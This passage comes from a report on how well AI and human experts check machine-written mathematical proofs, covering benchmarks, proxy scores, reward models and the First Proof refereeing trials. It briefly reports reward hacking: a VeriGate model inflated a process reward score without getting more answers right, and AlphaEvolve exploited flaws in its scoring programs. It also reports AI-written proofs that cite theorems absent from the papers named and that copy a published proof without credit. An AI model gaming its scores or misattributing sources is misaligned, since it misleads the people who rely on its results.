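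Experts gave the resulting system 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 verification runs. Putnam problems need far less specialised knowledge than research does.

The choice of training proofs can also make a verifier too strict. Kong and colleagues sent difficult proofs to experts, and most turned out to be wrong. After training on these, their verifier accepted only 56.8% of valid proofs. They then had models repair wrong proofs by following the experts' corrections. Adding about 1,200 repaired proofs to the training data raised the share of valid proofs accepted to 81.4%.

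### How AI verifiers compare with experts

Published error rates depend on the level of the mathematics and on how much help the verifier gets. Besides FirstProof-Eval, the main benchmarks are ProofBench (Ma and colleagues), QEDBench (Gonzalez and colleagues), AdvancedMathBench (Kong and colleagues), and the theoretical computer science benchmark in *TCS-BENCH* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026).

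| Benchmark | Level | Expert-marked proofs | Models tested as checkers include | Help given to the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofBench | School and undergraduate competitions | 435 | o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 | Varies, from none to a reference solution and marking scheme |
| QEDBench | Upper undergraduate to early graduate | Over 1,300 | GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 | A marking scheme |
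| AdvancedMathBench | Undergraduate courses and doctoral exams | 888 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | None |
| TCS-Bench | Research | 100 | Gemini 3.1 Flash | The published proof |
| FirstProof-Eval | Research | 94 | gpt-oss-120b, GPT-5 mini | None |

ProofBench gives the cleanest measure of how much a reference answer helps, because the same models marked the same proofs with and without one. Both GPT-5 and o3 were less accurate without one. GPT-5's mark was within one point (out of seven) of the experts' mark for 73.2% of proofs when it had a reference solution and a marking scheme, but for only 46.5% when it had neither. When two experts marked the same proof, they were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

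TCS-Bench shows that a cheap model can check research-level proofs well when it is given the published proof. Its checker calls Gemini 3.1 Flash four times, with instructions tuned for this task, and accepts a proof if at least three calls approve. It agreed with experts on more than 90% of 100 proofs, half of which were correct. Someone checking a new theorem would have no published proof to give the model.

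On QEDBench, a model's overall pass rate was a poor guide to its reliability. Experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. DeepSeek-V3 had the closest pass rate, 72.2%, but only because its mistakes partly cancelled out. It passed 39.6% of the flawed proofs and rejected 12.3% of the sound ones. The models also tended to be too generous in combinatorics and too harsh in complex analysis, where they required full detail for routine steps that experts accept without it. Giving GPT-5.2 Pro stricter instructions barely changed its agreement with the experts.

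AdvancedMathBench tests the most recent models and gives them no help. It scores them by balanced F1, which is the harmonic mean, 2AB/(A + B), of the share A of valid proofs accepted and the share B of invalid proofs rejected. A checker that accepts every proof or rejects every proof scores zero. In the last column below, a rejection earns credit only if the checker's reasons also agree with the experts' analysis.

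| Model | False pass rate | False rejection rate | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 26.7% | 21.1% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 54.4 | 51.0 |

The best score with reasons is 65.1. The models differ mainly in how strict they are. Claude Opus 4.8's objections were more likely to be justified than its approvals. GPT-5.5 caught many more invalid proofs but also rejected a fifth of the valid ones. These rates would probably be better on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which another AI verifier had given inconsistent verdicts.

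A model that is good at writing proofs isn't necessarily good at checking them. On 31 doctoral-level problems, models' overall checking scores were only weakly related to how well they wrote proofs (a rank correlation of 0.21, where 1 would be perfect agreement), mainly because some strong writers rejected too many valid proofs. Models that wrote better proofs were, however, better at rejecting invalid ones (0.78). GPT-5.5 also missed kinds of error that it rarely made. Structural errors, such as an incomplete argument, accounted for 2 of its 94 failed proofs but 25 of the 112 cases in which it passed an invalid proof.

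Experts' marks contain errors too. Nie and colleagues re-examined the 42 solutions marked valid in Hard2Verify, a set of AI-written competition solutions, and found that five were invalid. One dealt with a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The solution claimed that the smaller rectangles must form parallel strips. This is false because one rectangle can fill the top half of a square while two others sit side by side in the bottom half.

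Results for the models of late 2026 are scarce. In October 2026, Ospanov and colleagues published a comparison of 20 models on 48 olympiad solutions into which people had inserted errors. No model agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other. At university level and above, the newest models with published error rates are those in AdvancedMathBench, which appeared in July. Later models probably do better, but the missed error in the Manin constant paper shows that they can still miss errors.

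Inserting errors is also a practical way to test a verifier on a particular subject. Someone with a candidate proof in graph theory can take a published proof in the same area, reverse an inequality or delete a necessary case, and see whether the verifier finds the error. Running the verifier on the unaltered proof shows whether it raises false objections. A verifier that fails this test shouldn't be trusted with the candidate proof, and one that passes could still miss real errors, which may be subtler than planted ones.

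### Shared blind spots

A model that checks its own proof may miss an error for the same reason it made the error. For example, in the quantum field theory proof that Banerjee and Bhattacharjee examined, the deductions from the false claim were all valid, so a checker that accepted the claim would have had no reason to flag an error.

OpenAI's attempts at First Proof illustrate the risk. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI's process included exchanges between its internal model and ChatGPT, partly for verification. One of the proofs the company had been confident in turned out to be wrong. ChatGPT's involvement did not prevent the mistake, though the report doesn't establish that a shared blind spot caused it.

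A second checker helps more when it misses different errors from the first. Suppose two checkers each miss 30% of fatal errors. If their mistakes are independent, only 9% of fatal errors get past both, but if they miss exactly the same errors, 30% still do. The real figure is probably in between, and it can't be calculated from the two error rates alone.

A checking model from another company may share fewer of the prover's misconceptions, but it may still share some because both models learn from much of the same mathematical writing. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) argues that a check should come from a source that agreement between models cannot satisfy, such as a proof assistant's kernel.

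Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no favouritism among AI judges. After adjusting for the quality of the proofs and each judge's general strictness, they found that models raised or lowered the marks of their own family by at most about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. This rules out a large bias in the average mark, though two related models could still overlook the same errors. Shao and colleagues' proof writer was lenient when judging its own proofs, but a separate verifier built on the same kind of model easily found the flaws. This is evidence that some blind spots come from the task and not from a lack of knowledge, so a fresh session with instructions to look for errors is worth trying even when no other model is available.

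Even if models share blind spots, a person can often check a specific objection quickly, whichever model produced it, so it doesn't have to be taken on trust. Anyone can confirm the objection to the proof about rectangles by drawing three of them, although the experts who first marked that proof accepted it. A specialist can say at once whether a subgroup is linear by convention. It is therefore better to ask a verifier for the exact passage, the reason it fails and, if possible, a counterexample than for a verdict or a level of confidence.

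Some objections take longer to check, such as a report that a step lacks justification. The reader may have to find the missing argument before knowing whether the gap matters. If the objection is false, the proof may still be wrong, since models sometimes reject invalid proofs for bad reasons.

The reply also applies only when a model reports an error. If the model passes the proof, a person has nothing specific to check, so the pass is subject to all of the model's blind spots. When many varied searches have found no error in a proof, a reader can ask the verifier for fuller derivations of the hardest steps, like those the step-level method produces, and check them.

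## Scoring a solution without judging its steps

An AI verifier has to follow an argument to find what is wrong with it. A proxy verifier, which can work without following the argument, is a score that tends to correlate with correctness but doesn't establish it. Casting out nines is an old example. To check that 41 × 41 = 1,681, you add up the digits of each number until one digit is left. Each 41 becomes 5, and 5 × 5 = 25, which becomes 7. 1,681 becomes 16 and then 7, so the results match and the answer passes. The check doesn't depend on how anyone did the multiplication. It catches most slips, but it would also pass 1,861, which has the same digits in a different order.

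### Testing a solution by what it teaches

Son and colleagues propose a proxy called Consequence-Based Utility. They assume that a correct solution contains a method, so a model that has read it should do better on similar problems. They compare this with the Riemann hypothesis, which supported many other results while it was still unproved.

A language model, the solver, receives the original question, the candidate solution as a worked example, and a related question whose answer is already known. It attempts the related question, and a program compares its final answer with the known one. The candidate's score is

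U(C) = (1/nT) × Σᵢ Σₜ v(i, t),

where n is the number of related questions and T is the number of attempts at each. The term v(i, t) is 1 if attempt t at question i gives the right answer, and 0 otherwise. U(C) is therefore the share of attempts that succeed.

For example, suppose the question is how many ways there are to cover a 2 × 10 board with dominoes. Candidate A uses the fact that every covering ends in either one upright domino or two flat ones, so the number for each length is the sum of the numbers for the two previous lengths. This gives 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on up to 89, which is correct. Candidate B doubles the number for each extra column and gets 512. The invented results below are for a weak solver that tries each of five related questions eight times.

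| Related question | Right answers after reading A (of 8) | Right answers after reading B (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Cover a 2 × 3 board with dominoes | 8 | 8 |
| Cover a 2 × 12 board with dominoes | 7 | 2 |
| Cover a 1 × 11 strip with tiles of length 1 and 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Cover a 1 × 10 strip with tiles of length 1, 2 and 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Cover a 9 × 10 board with dominoes | 0 | 0 |
| U(C) | 26/40 = 0.65 | 16/40 = 0.40 |

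A ranks above B. The 2 × 3 and 9 × 10 boards don't help to separate them, because the solver can count the coverings of the first without help, and A's method doesn't help with the second. Without those two questions, A would score 0.75 and B would score 0.33.

### Results on research problems

Son and colleagues tested the method on ExpertMath, a set of 70 research-level problems written by university mathematicians, who also wrote up to two related questions for each. They aimed for questions that are straightforward for someone who understands the original problem, for instance because the same key lemma solves both. For the problem about the asymptotic Hecke algebra of type D₈, one related question asks for the same number in type E₇.

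Each problem comes with ten candidate solutions, one by an expert and nine by models. Four of the nine are correct, so a candidate picked at random would be correct half the time. Reviewers compared each model's answer with the expert's and read the derivation.

The researchers compared Consequence-Based Utility with AI verifiers that rate a solution from 1 to 10, and with reward models, which are networks trained to score solutions. Some reward models write a short critique before giving a score. The two that give only a number scored each candidate solution once, and all the other methods scored each one 64 times.

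| Method | Top-ranked candidate is correct | A correct candidate outranks a wrong one | Expert's solution outscores the average wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence-Based Utility (GPT-OSS-120B) | 76.3% | 79.6% | 82.9% |
| AI verifier (GPT-OSS-120B) | 67.2% | 71.4% | 48.6% |
| Consequence-Based Utility (Qwen3-235B) | 73.4% | 71.4% | 81.4% |
| AI verifier (Qwen3-235B) | 62.6% | 69.5% | 67.1% |
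| Reward model with critique (Qwen3-235B) | 65.4% | 67.9% | 27.1% |
| Reward model, number only (Qwen2.5-Math) | 36.9% | 34.1% | 1.6% |
| Reward model, number only (AceMath) | 8.2% | 20.8% | 0% |

Consequence-Based Utility did better than an AI verifier built on the same model in nearly every comparison. The main exception was that the Qwen3-235B verifier put more of the correct solutions in its top five (80.0% against 74.2%). The lead in the first column amounts to about six problems for GPT-OSS-120B, so its exact size is uncertain.

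The largest gains are in the last column. Experts' solutions are often terse, and AI verifiers can wrongly mark them down for it. A solver can use an unpolished example if the idea is there, but it needs the steps, which may be why the method caught wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. Son and colleagues looked at 112 wrong solutions that GPT-OSS-120B rated above average as a verifier but that had below-average utility, and 80 of them lacked steps needed to reconstruct the argument.

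### When a useful solution is wrong

A solution with a wrong answer can still show the right method. In the domino example, a third candidate might use A's method, make a mistake in the last addition and answer 88. It would score about as well as A. A fourth candidate might correctly list all 89 coverings, but this would not help the solver with other boards, so it could score below the third.

A wrong solution can also score well in real mathematics. The wrong D₈ candidate correctly reduces the problem to counting left cells. The E₇ question needs the same reduction, so a solver that knows how to count left cells could answer it correctly from this wrong example. Kempe's failed proof of the four colour theorem would probably score well too, since his method does prove that five colours suffice.

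Correct solutions often scored poorly in ExpertMath. With GPT-OSS-120B as the solver, a rule that kept only solutions scoring above the average for their problem would have rejected 43% of the experts' solutions. Across the four solvers, the same rule would have passed 8% to 14% of the wrong solutions.

Worked examples can also make a solver worse. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, gave five reasoning models good solutions to problems closely matched to the ones they had to solve. Accuracy fell for every model. On problems from AIME 2025, a US school competition, a single example lowered it by roughly 6% to 16%. Because the two problems were worded alike, the models sometimes copied steps that didn't apply. The ranking of candidates wouldn't change if they all lowered accuracy equally, but a correct solution could rank below a wrong one if the solver is more likely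 to copy from it. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the effect may be smaller in larger ones.

For an open problem, the main difficulty is finding the related questions. ExpertMath could choose questions that use the same key lemma because the solution was already known, but nobody knows the key lemma of an open problem. Special cases with known answers are the obvious substitute, but they may be solvable by methods unrelated to the general case.

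Son and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Pro write the related questions, and kept those on which three models agreed about the answer. With GPT-OSS-20B on problems generated from research papers, the top-ranked candidate was correct 72.1% of the time, compared with 45.0% for an AI verifier. No expert had marked these candidates, so the correctness labels may be wrong.

The questions also have to be the right difficulty for the solver. On competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B often solved the related questions regardless of which example it had seen, and the AI verifier picked a correct candidate more often (93.5% against 85.6%). Son and colleagues leave tests on open problems to future work.

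### Agreement between attempts

If several attempts at a problem all arrive at 11,504, that number is probably right, because it is unlikely to come up repeatedly by accident. Using agreement as a proxy for correctness requires no related questions, but it fails when the attempts share an error. For example, everyone who assumes that D₈ has as many left cells as irreducible representations will get the same wrong answer, 170.

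Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often a model's wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If n attempts are wrong and nₐ of them give the answer a, the probability that two randomly chosen wrong attempts agree is

Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

For example, if four of six wrong attempts answer 170 and the other two give different numbers, the probability is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.4.

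Althoubi compared the answers of two Qwen3 models with and without written reasoning. Reasoning made each model's wrong answers match more often in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on one set of competition problems, the probability that wrong answers matched rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Voting was still about as useful overall because the models were wrong less often with reasoning, but their agreement was more misleading when they were wrong.

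On hard science questions, agreement among a model's answers can be almost useless as a sign that the answer is right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports results for two small models on the questions where each model's answers agreed most. The majority answer was right only 52.5% of the time for one model and 28.6% for the other.

More attempts don't remove a shared error. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes n correlated ones are worth:

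n / (1 + (n − 1)γ),

where γ measures the correlation between votes. If γ is 0.2, then 16 votes are worth 4 independent ones, 64 are worth 4.7, and no number of votes is worth more than 5.

Models from different developers share fewer errors. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four such models solve each problem once, then used their most common answer to choose among 12 candidate solutions written by one of the four. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, 17 had at least one correct candidate, and this method picked a correct one for all 17. A majority vote among the 12 candidates did so for 11 problems, and scoring by a single model did so for 9.

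Liu also measured how often all the models gave the same wrong answer. This never happened on those 30 problems, but with so few, the true rate could still be almost 10%. It happened 3% of the time on graduate-level science questions and 14.3% of the time on a test with ten answer options, where wrong answers are more likely to match.

Agreement among attempts is much less informative when the problem asks for a proof. Ten proofs can reach the same true conclusion and all be invalid. If the question is whether a conjecture is true, only one wrong answer is possible, so wrong attempts always agree. Son and colleagues left voting out of their comparison because the validity of a research solution often can't be reduced to a single answer.

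Comparing independent answers can still help check numbers inside a proof. OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts on the Hodge conjecture depended on a certain count being zero. Several models could have calculated that count independently, given the paper's sign convention but not its result. A disagreement might have exposed the error.

### Reward models

*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes outcome reward models, which score the final answer, from process reward models, which score each step. Even a process reward model gives the reader only numbers, with no objection to check.

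Reward models commonly learn from pairs of solutions in which one is marked as better. Training adjusts the scores R so that the probability of preferring solution a to solution b is

1 / (1 + e^(R(b) − R(a))).

A solution that scores 2 points higher should win about 88% of the time. The model can lower its training error by using any feature that distinguishes the better solutions, even one unrelated to correctness.

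Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, tested a rule based only on surface clues on a set of AI-written proofs marked by people. The rule calls a proof wrong if the problem contains the word "triangle". Otherwise, it calls the proof correct only if the proof contains a row of three dashes. The rule was right 65% of the time and beat GPT-4.1. It worked because models often failed at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, used dashes to separate sections.

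Mahdavi and colleagues also trained a language model to judge proofs. On a harder set, the share of its approved proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. But on a balanced set of problems with known final answers, the share of approved solutions with the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%, which is within normal variation. They suspect that the model mostly learned to recognise the style of a bad proof, such as missing justifications.

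On ExpertMath, AceMath ranked the wrong solution higher in about 79% of pairs. Reversing its ranking would have worked as well as the best version of Consequence-Based Utility, but nobody could have known to reverse it without the experts' labels. Son and colleagues attribute the reward models' poor results to their much smaller computing budget. A single noisy run could explain picking the correct solution about half the time, but not so much less often than that. AceMath more likely gives higher scores to something that wrong research solutions have more often than correct ones.

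A high score from a reward model is weak evidence that a proof is correct if the prover was trained to raise that same model's score. *VeriGate* (2026) trained a model on the score from a process reward model, and the score rose rapidly while the correctness of the final answers hardly changed. AlphaEvolve similarly exploited flaws in its scoring programs.

### Ranking candidates before review

Suppose experts read 100 candidate solutions in order of score, and only one is valid. The best version of Consequence-Based Utility ranks a valid solution above a wrong one 79.6% of the time, so the experts would read about 20 wrong solutions on average before reaching the valid one, compared with about 50 in random order. With the GPT-OSS-120B verifier, whose rate is 71.4%, they would read about 28.

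These averages may hide losses, which is why Nie and colleagues object to judging a filter by them when valid solutions are rare. One score might always rank the valid solution about 21st. Another might rank it first four times out of five and last the fifth time. On average, both place it above about 80% of the wrong solutions. If the experts have time for only 30 papers, they will always find the valid solution with the first score but miss it a fifth of the time with the second. It is therefore safer to use a proxy to decide what to read first than what to discard, and to read a few low-ranked candidates as well.

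A high rank can't certify a theorem, because it shows only that the other candidates scored lower. A pool of 100 wrong proofs would still have a top-ranked one. Even in ExpertMath, where half of the candidates were correct, the best method's first choice was wrong for about a quarter of the problems. A perfect score of U(C) = 1 would mean the solver answered every related question correctly, which might happen with a flawless proof or with a flawed one like Kempe's.

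## Review by human experts

A specialist still has to read whatever scores highest. Journals have long organised this kind of reading. An editor sends a submitted paper to one or more referees, who are experts in the subject and usually work unpaid and anonymously, and then uses their reports to help decide whether to publish it. For a typical proof this takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

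### How a referee reads a long proof

Most referees start on a long proof by learning its strategy rather than reading line by line from the first page. They look for the main lemmas, how the theorem follows from them, and why one would expect them to be true. This helps them identify the steps the proof most depends on, where they spend most of their reading time.

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) published reports by specialists who checked AI-written solutions to ten research problems. Problem 5 asks whether a certain random process can have more than one long-run distribution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution needed a property to hold everywhere, which ChatGPT called the key point. The theorem it cited gives the property only almost everywhere, which allows exceptions with total probability zero. The rest of the argument couldn't close this gap, and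 all three referees recommended rejection. Abouzaid and colleagues add that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error.

Testing a claim on examples is often faster than following its derivation. Problem 4 concerns maps between four-dimensional boxes, and the first page of one solution contained two inequalities about them. A referee tested these by scaling both boxes by a factor c. That multiplies the left side of each inequality by c⁴ and the right side by c⁵, so each inequality fails when c is very small or very large, depending on its direction.

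Experts can also recognize when a lemma is suspiciously strong. In problem 3, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed that a lemma followed from published work. The referees noticed that even a slightly weaker version would prove a form of an open conjecture. The cited sources didn't contain the lemma, and the solution didn't derive it.

Referees have to look up the results a proof cites, at least for the steps that matter. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to problem 4 quotes a theorem that is essentially the same as the problem, and attributes it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who set the problem. Guth was well placed to know that the paper contains no such statement.

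Referees give the rest of the proof less attention, and may skim a page of routine estimates because the method is familiar and the author has a good record. This is reasonable when time is limited, but it is also how Voevodsky's false lemma survived for years. An AI-written proof has no author whose record could justify that trust.

### What acceptance by a journal means

When a journal accepts a paper, its editors have judged the result new and interesting enough, and the referees have found no error that the author failed to fix. Nobody promises to have checked every line, and the *Annals* papers with missing assumptions had all passed this process. Mathematicians gain some of their confidence in a theorem only later, as they lecture on it, generalise it and use it in ways that would probably expose a serious mistake.

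A rejection doesn't show that a proof is wrong. One solution to problem 7 was mathematically correct, but the referees agreed that it would not meet publication standards because it was far too long and badly written.

### The Kepler conjecture

The best-known case of referees reaching their limit is the proof of the Kepler conjecture. In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal spheres fills a larger fraction of space than the usual way of stacking oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74.05%. Thomas Hales, working with his student Samuel Ferguson, completed a proof in 1998, with 250 pages of text and about three gigabytes of programs and data.

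The proof reduces a question about infinitely many spheres to a long list of cases:

1. Hales gave a score to each possible cluster of spheres around a central one. An arrangement denser than Kepler's would have to contain a cluster that scored above a certain bound.
2. He represented clusters as networks of points and lines. A computer listed every network that a cluster with such a high score could have, and there were about 5,000.
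3. For each network, the computer solved linear programs, which find the largest value a quantity can take under a list of linear constraints. About 100,000 of these showed that no cluster scores above the bound.

The constraints needed proofs of their own, which the computer supplied using interval arithmetic.

The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed a panel of 12 referees led by Gábor Fejes Tóth. They ran a seminar on the proof and tested many of its claims. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, told Hales that every claim they tested was correct, though some had taken weeks to confirm. In 2003, after about four years, Fejes Tóth reported that the panel was 99% certain the proof was right. The referees could not certify all the computer calculations, and MacPherson wrote that they had "run out of energy".

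The 99% figure was an opinion, based largely on those spot checks. Spot checks are good evidence that most of a proof is right, but much weaker evidence that all of it is. If 3% of a proof's claims were wrong, referees who checked 100 claims at random would still find no errors about one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Referees can do better by checking the claims most likely to be wrong, but those are hard to pick out from gigabytes of computer output.

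The *Annals* published the theoretical part of the proof in 2005, and a fuller version appeared in another journal in 2006. Hales wanted more certainty than the panel could give. In January 2003 he had announced Flyspeck, a project to write a proof in which a machine could check every step. He expected it to take about 20 years, but the team finished in August 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. Checking one family of inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours.

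The referees had been right about the theorem, but the original text contained mistakes, and Hales and several colleagues published a list of corrections in 2010. The formal proof follows a revised version of the argument that divides space differently, so it establishes Kepler's claim but does not verify every line of the 1998 text.

### First Proof's first batch

The Kepler referees spent years on one proof, but in February 2026 mathematicians had to deal with many short AI-written proofs at once. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research, mostly lemmas for larger works. They had already answered each question with a proof of about five pages or less, but had never made the answers public. They posted the answers in encrypted form and released readable versions on 13 February, about a week after the questions.

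An expert has to read each attempt, even when the author's answer is available, because a question can have several correct proofs or several counterexamples. The project had no grading scheme, and mathematicians instead discussed the attempts on a message board. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that AI systems together solved at least six of the ten questions, and that the organisers found some solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness". Armstrong, Kempe and Munos's *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, written after the challenge ended, describes the two questions the team believed its AI had solved as still "under audit".

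OpenAI had been confident in its proof for problem 2, but the proof turned out to be wrong. The company changed its assessment after First Proof published its comments and other mathematicians examined it. The problem is to determine whether a single function W works for every member π of a large family of representations, while a second function, V, may change with π. A checker has to track what may depend on what throughout the proof, because a proof that implicitly lets W change with π solves an easier problem.

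Experts also disagreed with one another. Google DeepMind counted six of Aletheia's answers as correct because most of the specialists it consulted thought so, but they were not unanimous about problem 8, the question about smoothing a surface with corners. Another AI-written proof for that problem had left a local-to-global gap. A majority vote can record such a disagreement but can't settle it. If one expert names a specific missing step, the others have to supply it or concede that the proof is incomplete.

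### The second batch

First Proof made its second batch, in June 2026, much more like journal refereeing. The organisers collected ten unpublished problems with human proofs of at most eight pages, and ran four AI systems on them without human help. The systems had 24 hours and could write up to 12 pages per problem. First Proof recruited 30 referees, three for each problem, and replaced the systems' names with those of animals. Two or three referees read each solution. They then chose one of four grades:

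- Essentially flawless: any remaining objections concern style.
- Minor revisions: the solution has a few errors that are easy to correct, or its exposition or citations need work.
- Major revisions: the strategy may work, but carrying it out requires significant repairs.
- Reject: nobody can see a clear way to save the strategy.

The hardest distinction to make was between minor and major revisions. The editors told referees who had found an error to call the revisions minor if they would trust a competent specialist to repair it without showing them the result. This is a practical way to separate a harmless gap from a serious one, but it relies on the referee's guess about a repair that nobody has written.

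An editorial board turned the reports into a single verdict for each solution. One system, ProofCouncil, produced nothing for problem 6 because of errors in OpenAI's service, which left 39 solutions.

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
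| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

If the first two grades count as passes, ProofCouncil solved six problems, UCLA's system and ChatGPT solved five each, and Momus solved one, though technical faults had corrupted some of Momus's runs. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil and UCLA's system are both built on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT on every problem it answered.

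The referees mostly agreed about which solutions were correct, but disagreed more about how bad the flawed ones were. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8 relies on a statement that it presents as known, but one of the works it cites proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the statement was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof, but found only some ideas and no complete argument. They debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions, and the editors rejected it. The gap is large, but it could be repaired if someone later proves the statement.

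Even a top grade can leave some doubt. One referee called UCLA's solution to problem 6 essentially flawless but warned that its tangled technical arguments made it "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Two other referees also found the mathematics correct, which is more reassuring than a single opinion when a solution is so hard to check.

Poor attribution was common. Problem 2 is a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had settled in an earlier paper. Three systems solved it by adapting Schwartz's proof. ProofCouncil's solution follows that paper line by line in places, down to the labels B, T, D and H, but never cites it. The editors thought a journal would probably have rejected such a paper immediately if a person had submitted it. First Proof still passed it, because the rules didn't allow a grade below minor revisions for a comprehensible, correct proof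 with bad citations.

Missing citations also make a proof harder to check. A reader who knows that an argument follows a published one can compare the two and concentrate on the differences. In problem 9, ProofCouncil listed the right papers at the end but called their results "standard" in the text. It didn't say which paper proved which result, so the referees had to match the claims to the sources themselves.

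Thirty referees did most of this work in two days at Harvard. That is 60 working days, or about a day and a half of expert time for each 12-page solution. Each solution had two or three readers, so a single report took between half and three-quarters of a day on average. Some solutions took far more effort than others. Moskowitz mentions correct ones so strange or clunky that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. A referee of ProofCouncil's solution to problem 10 thought an expert would need between two days and a week just to fix its problems. Mohammed Abouzaid named "how hard it is to check these solutions" as one of the main findings.

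### When nobody holds a solution

The authors had already solved the questions, which gave the referees an advantage they would not have with an open problem. Momus tried to prove the wrong answer to problems 1 and 8, so anyone who knew the right answers could reject both attempts without finding the faulty step. If the problems had been open, a referee would have had to find that step or prove the opposite.

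A known solution also shows where the difficulty lies. Problem 8's author said in advance that the hard part would be verifying that a certain map is well defined, so referees could check that passage first. The authors' own proofs were at most eight pages long, so everyone knew that short proofs existed, and a short answer deserved less suspicion than a short proof of a famous open problem would.

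This advantage has limits. The best solution to problem 5 used a different method from the authors', so the referees had to judge its key estimate on its merits. Problem 3 is to find the probabilities p for which a certain inequality always holds, and the authors didn't have a complete answer. They had proved the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ and suspected that it might hold up to 1/3. ProofCouncil proved it for a different set of values, including every p of the form 1/k, and the referees had to decide how much progress on an unfinished question counted as a solution.

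Experts' own answers can also be wrong. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) cites a review that found errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's older benchmark of problems with known final answers. Epoch AI revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. First Proof tried to prevent such errors by having another specialist referee each human proof before the test.

OpenAI announced a disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture on 20 May 2026, and there was no reference solution to check it against. The problem is how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Erdős conjectured that this number grows barely faster than n, meaning that for any ε > 0, it is at most n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. Mathematicians from outside OpenAI checked the argument and wrote a companion paper explaining it, so later readers did not have to start from the original proof.

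A computer could not check the disproof by counting pairs, because at any size it can handle, even a grid that obeys the conjecture looks like a counterexample. Points arranged in a suitable grid give about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c. With c = 1, for illustration, the exponent is about 1.18 when n has 100 digits and about 1.07 when n has a million digits. It approaches 1 as n grows, as the conjecture allows. A referee therefore has to confirm that the exponent for the disproof's construction stays above some fixed number greater than 1 for arbitrarily large n.

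Reviewers can also quickly check the construction against a known upper bound. Mathematicians proved in 1984 that the number of pairs is at most a constant times n^(4/3), so any argument that produces more must contain an error, even if nobody can find it. Checking results against theorems that limit the possible answers partly makes up for the missing solution.

### Masullo's 940 pages

Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote the second long proof, which he had worked on for about 12 years without AI. It was meant to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the claim about zeros to a large family of similar functions. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a draft on 20 November 2026, the day Alpöge announced the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

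*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Brian Conrad, Masullo's former adviser, had been reading the 940 pages for months, and that Vakil posted them a year earlier than planned. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of different AI models.

The news agency report 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026) describes problems in the draft, based on a summary by the mathematician John Baez. One important calculation may be wrong, one inference doesn't hold, and the final part contained only placeholder text where the main theorem should have been. Masullo responded that the draft was not fit to submit or circulate and was known to contain many errors. Conrad said it was undergoing major revision. Vakil, according to IANS (2026), said the reported problems would have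 to be resolved before anyone could accept the proof.

Conrad was helping to prepare an unfinished manuscript, and no public record shows which errors he had already found. The evidence therefore doesn't show that AI models did in eight hours what he had failed to do in months. A reader can also see without a model's help that the main theorem is missing. Unlike a referee's verdict, the reports name problems without establishing whether Masullo's strategy can work despite them, and that judgment may still take an expert months.

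The speed is still useful, because an author with a manuscript this long can now get a list of suspicious steps within a day, before asking a specialist to read any of it. The specialist can then focus on the strategy and on deciding which of the reported errors are real.

### Who reads when proofs arrive by the hundred?

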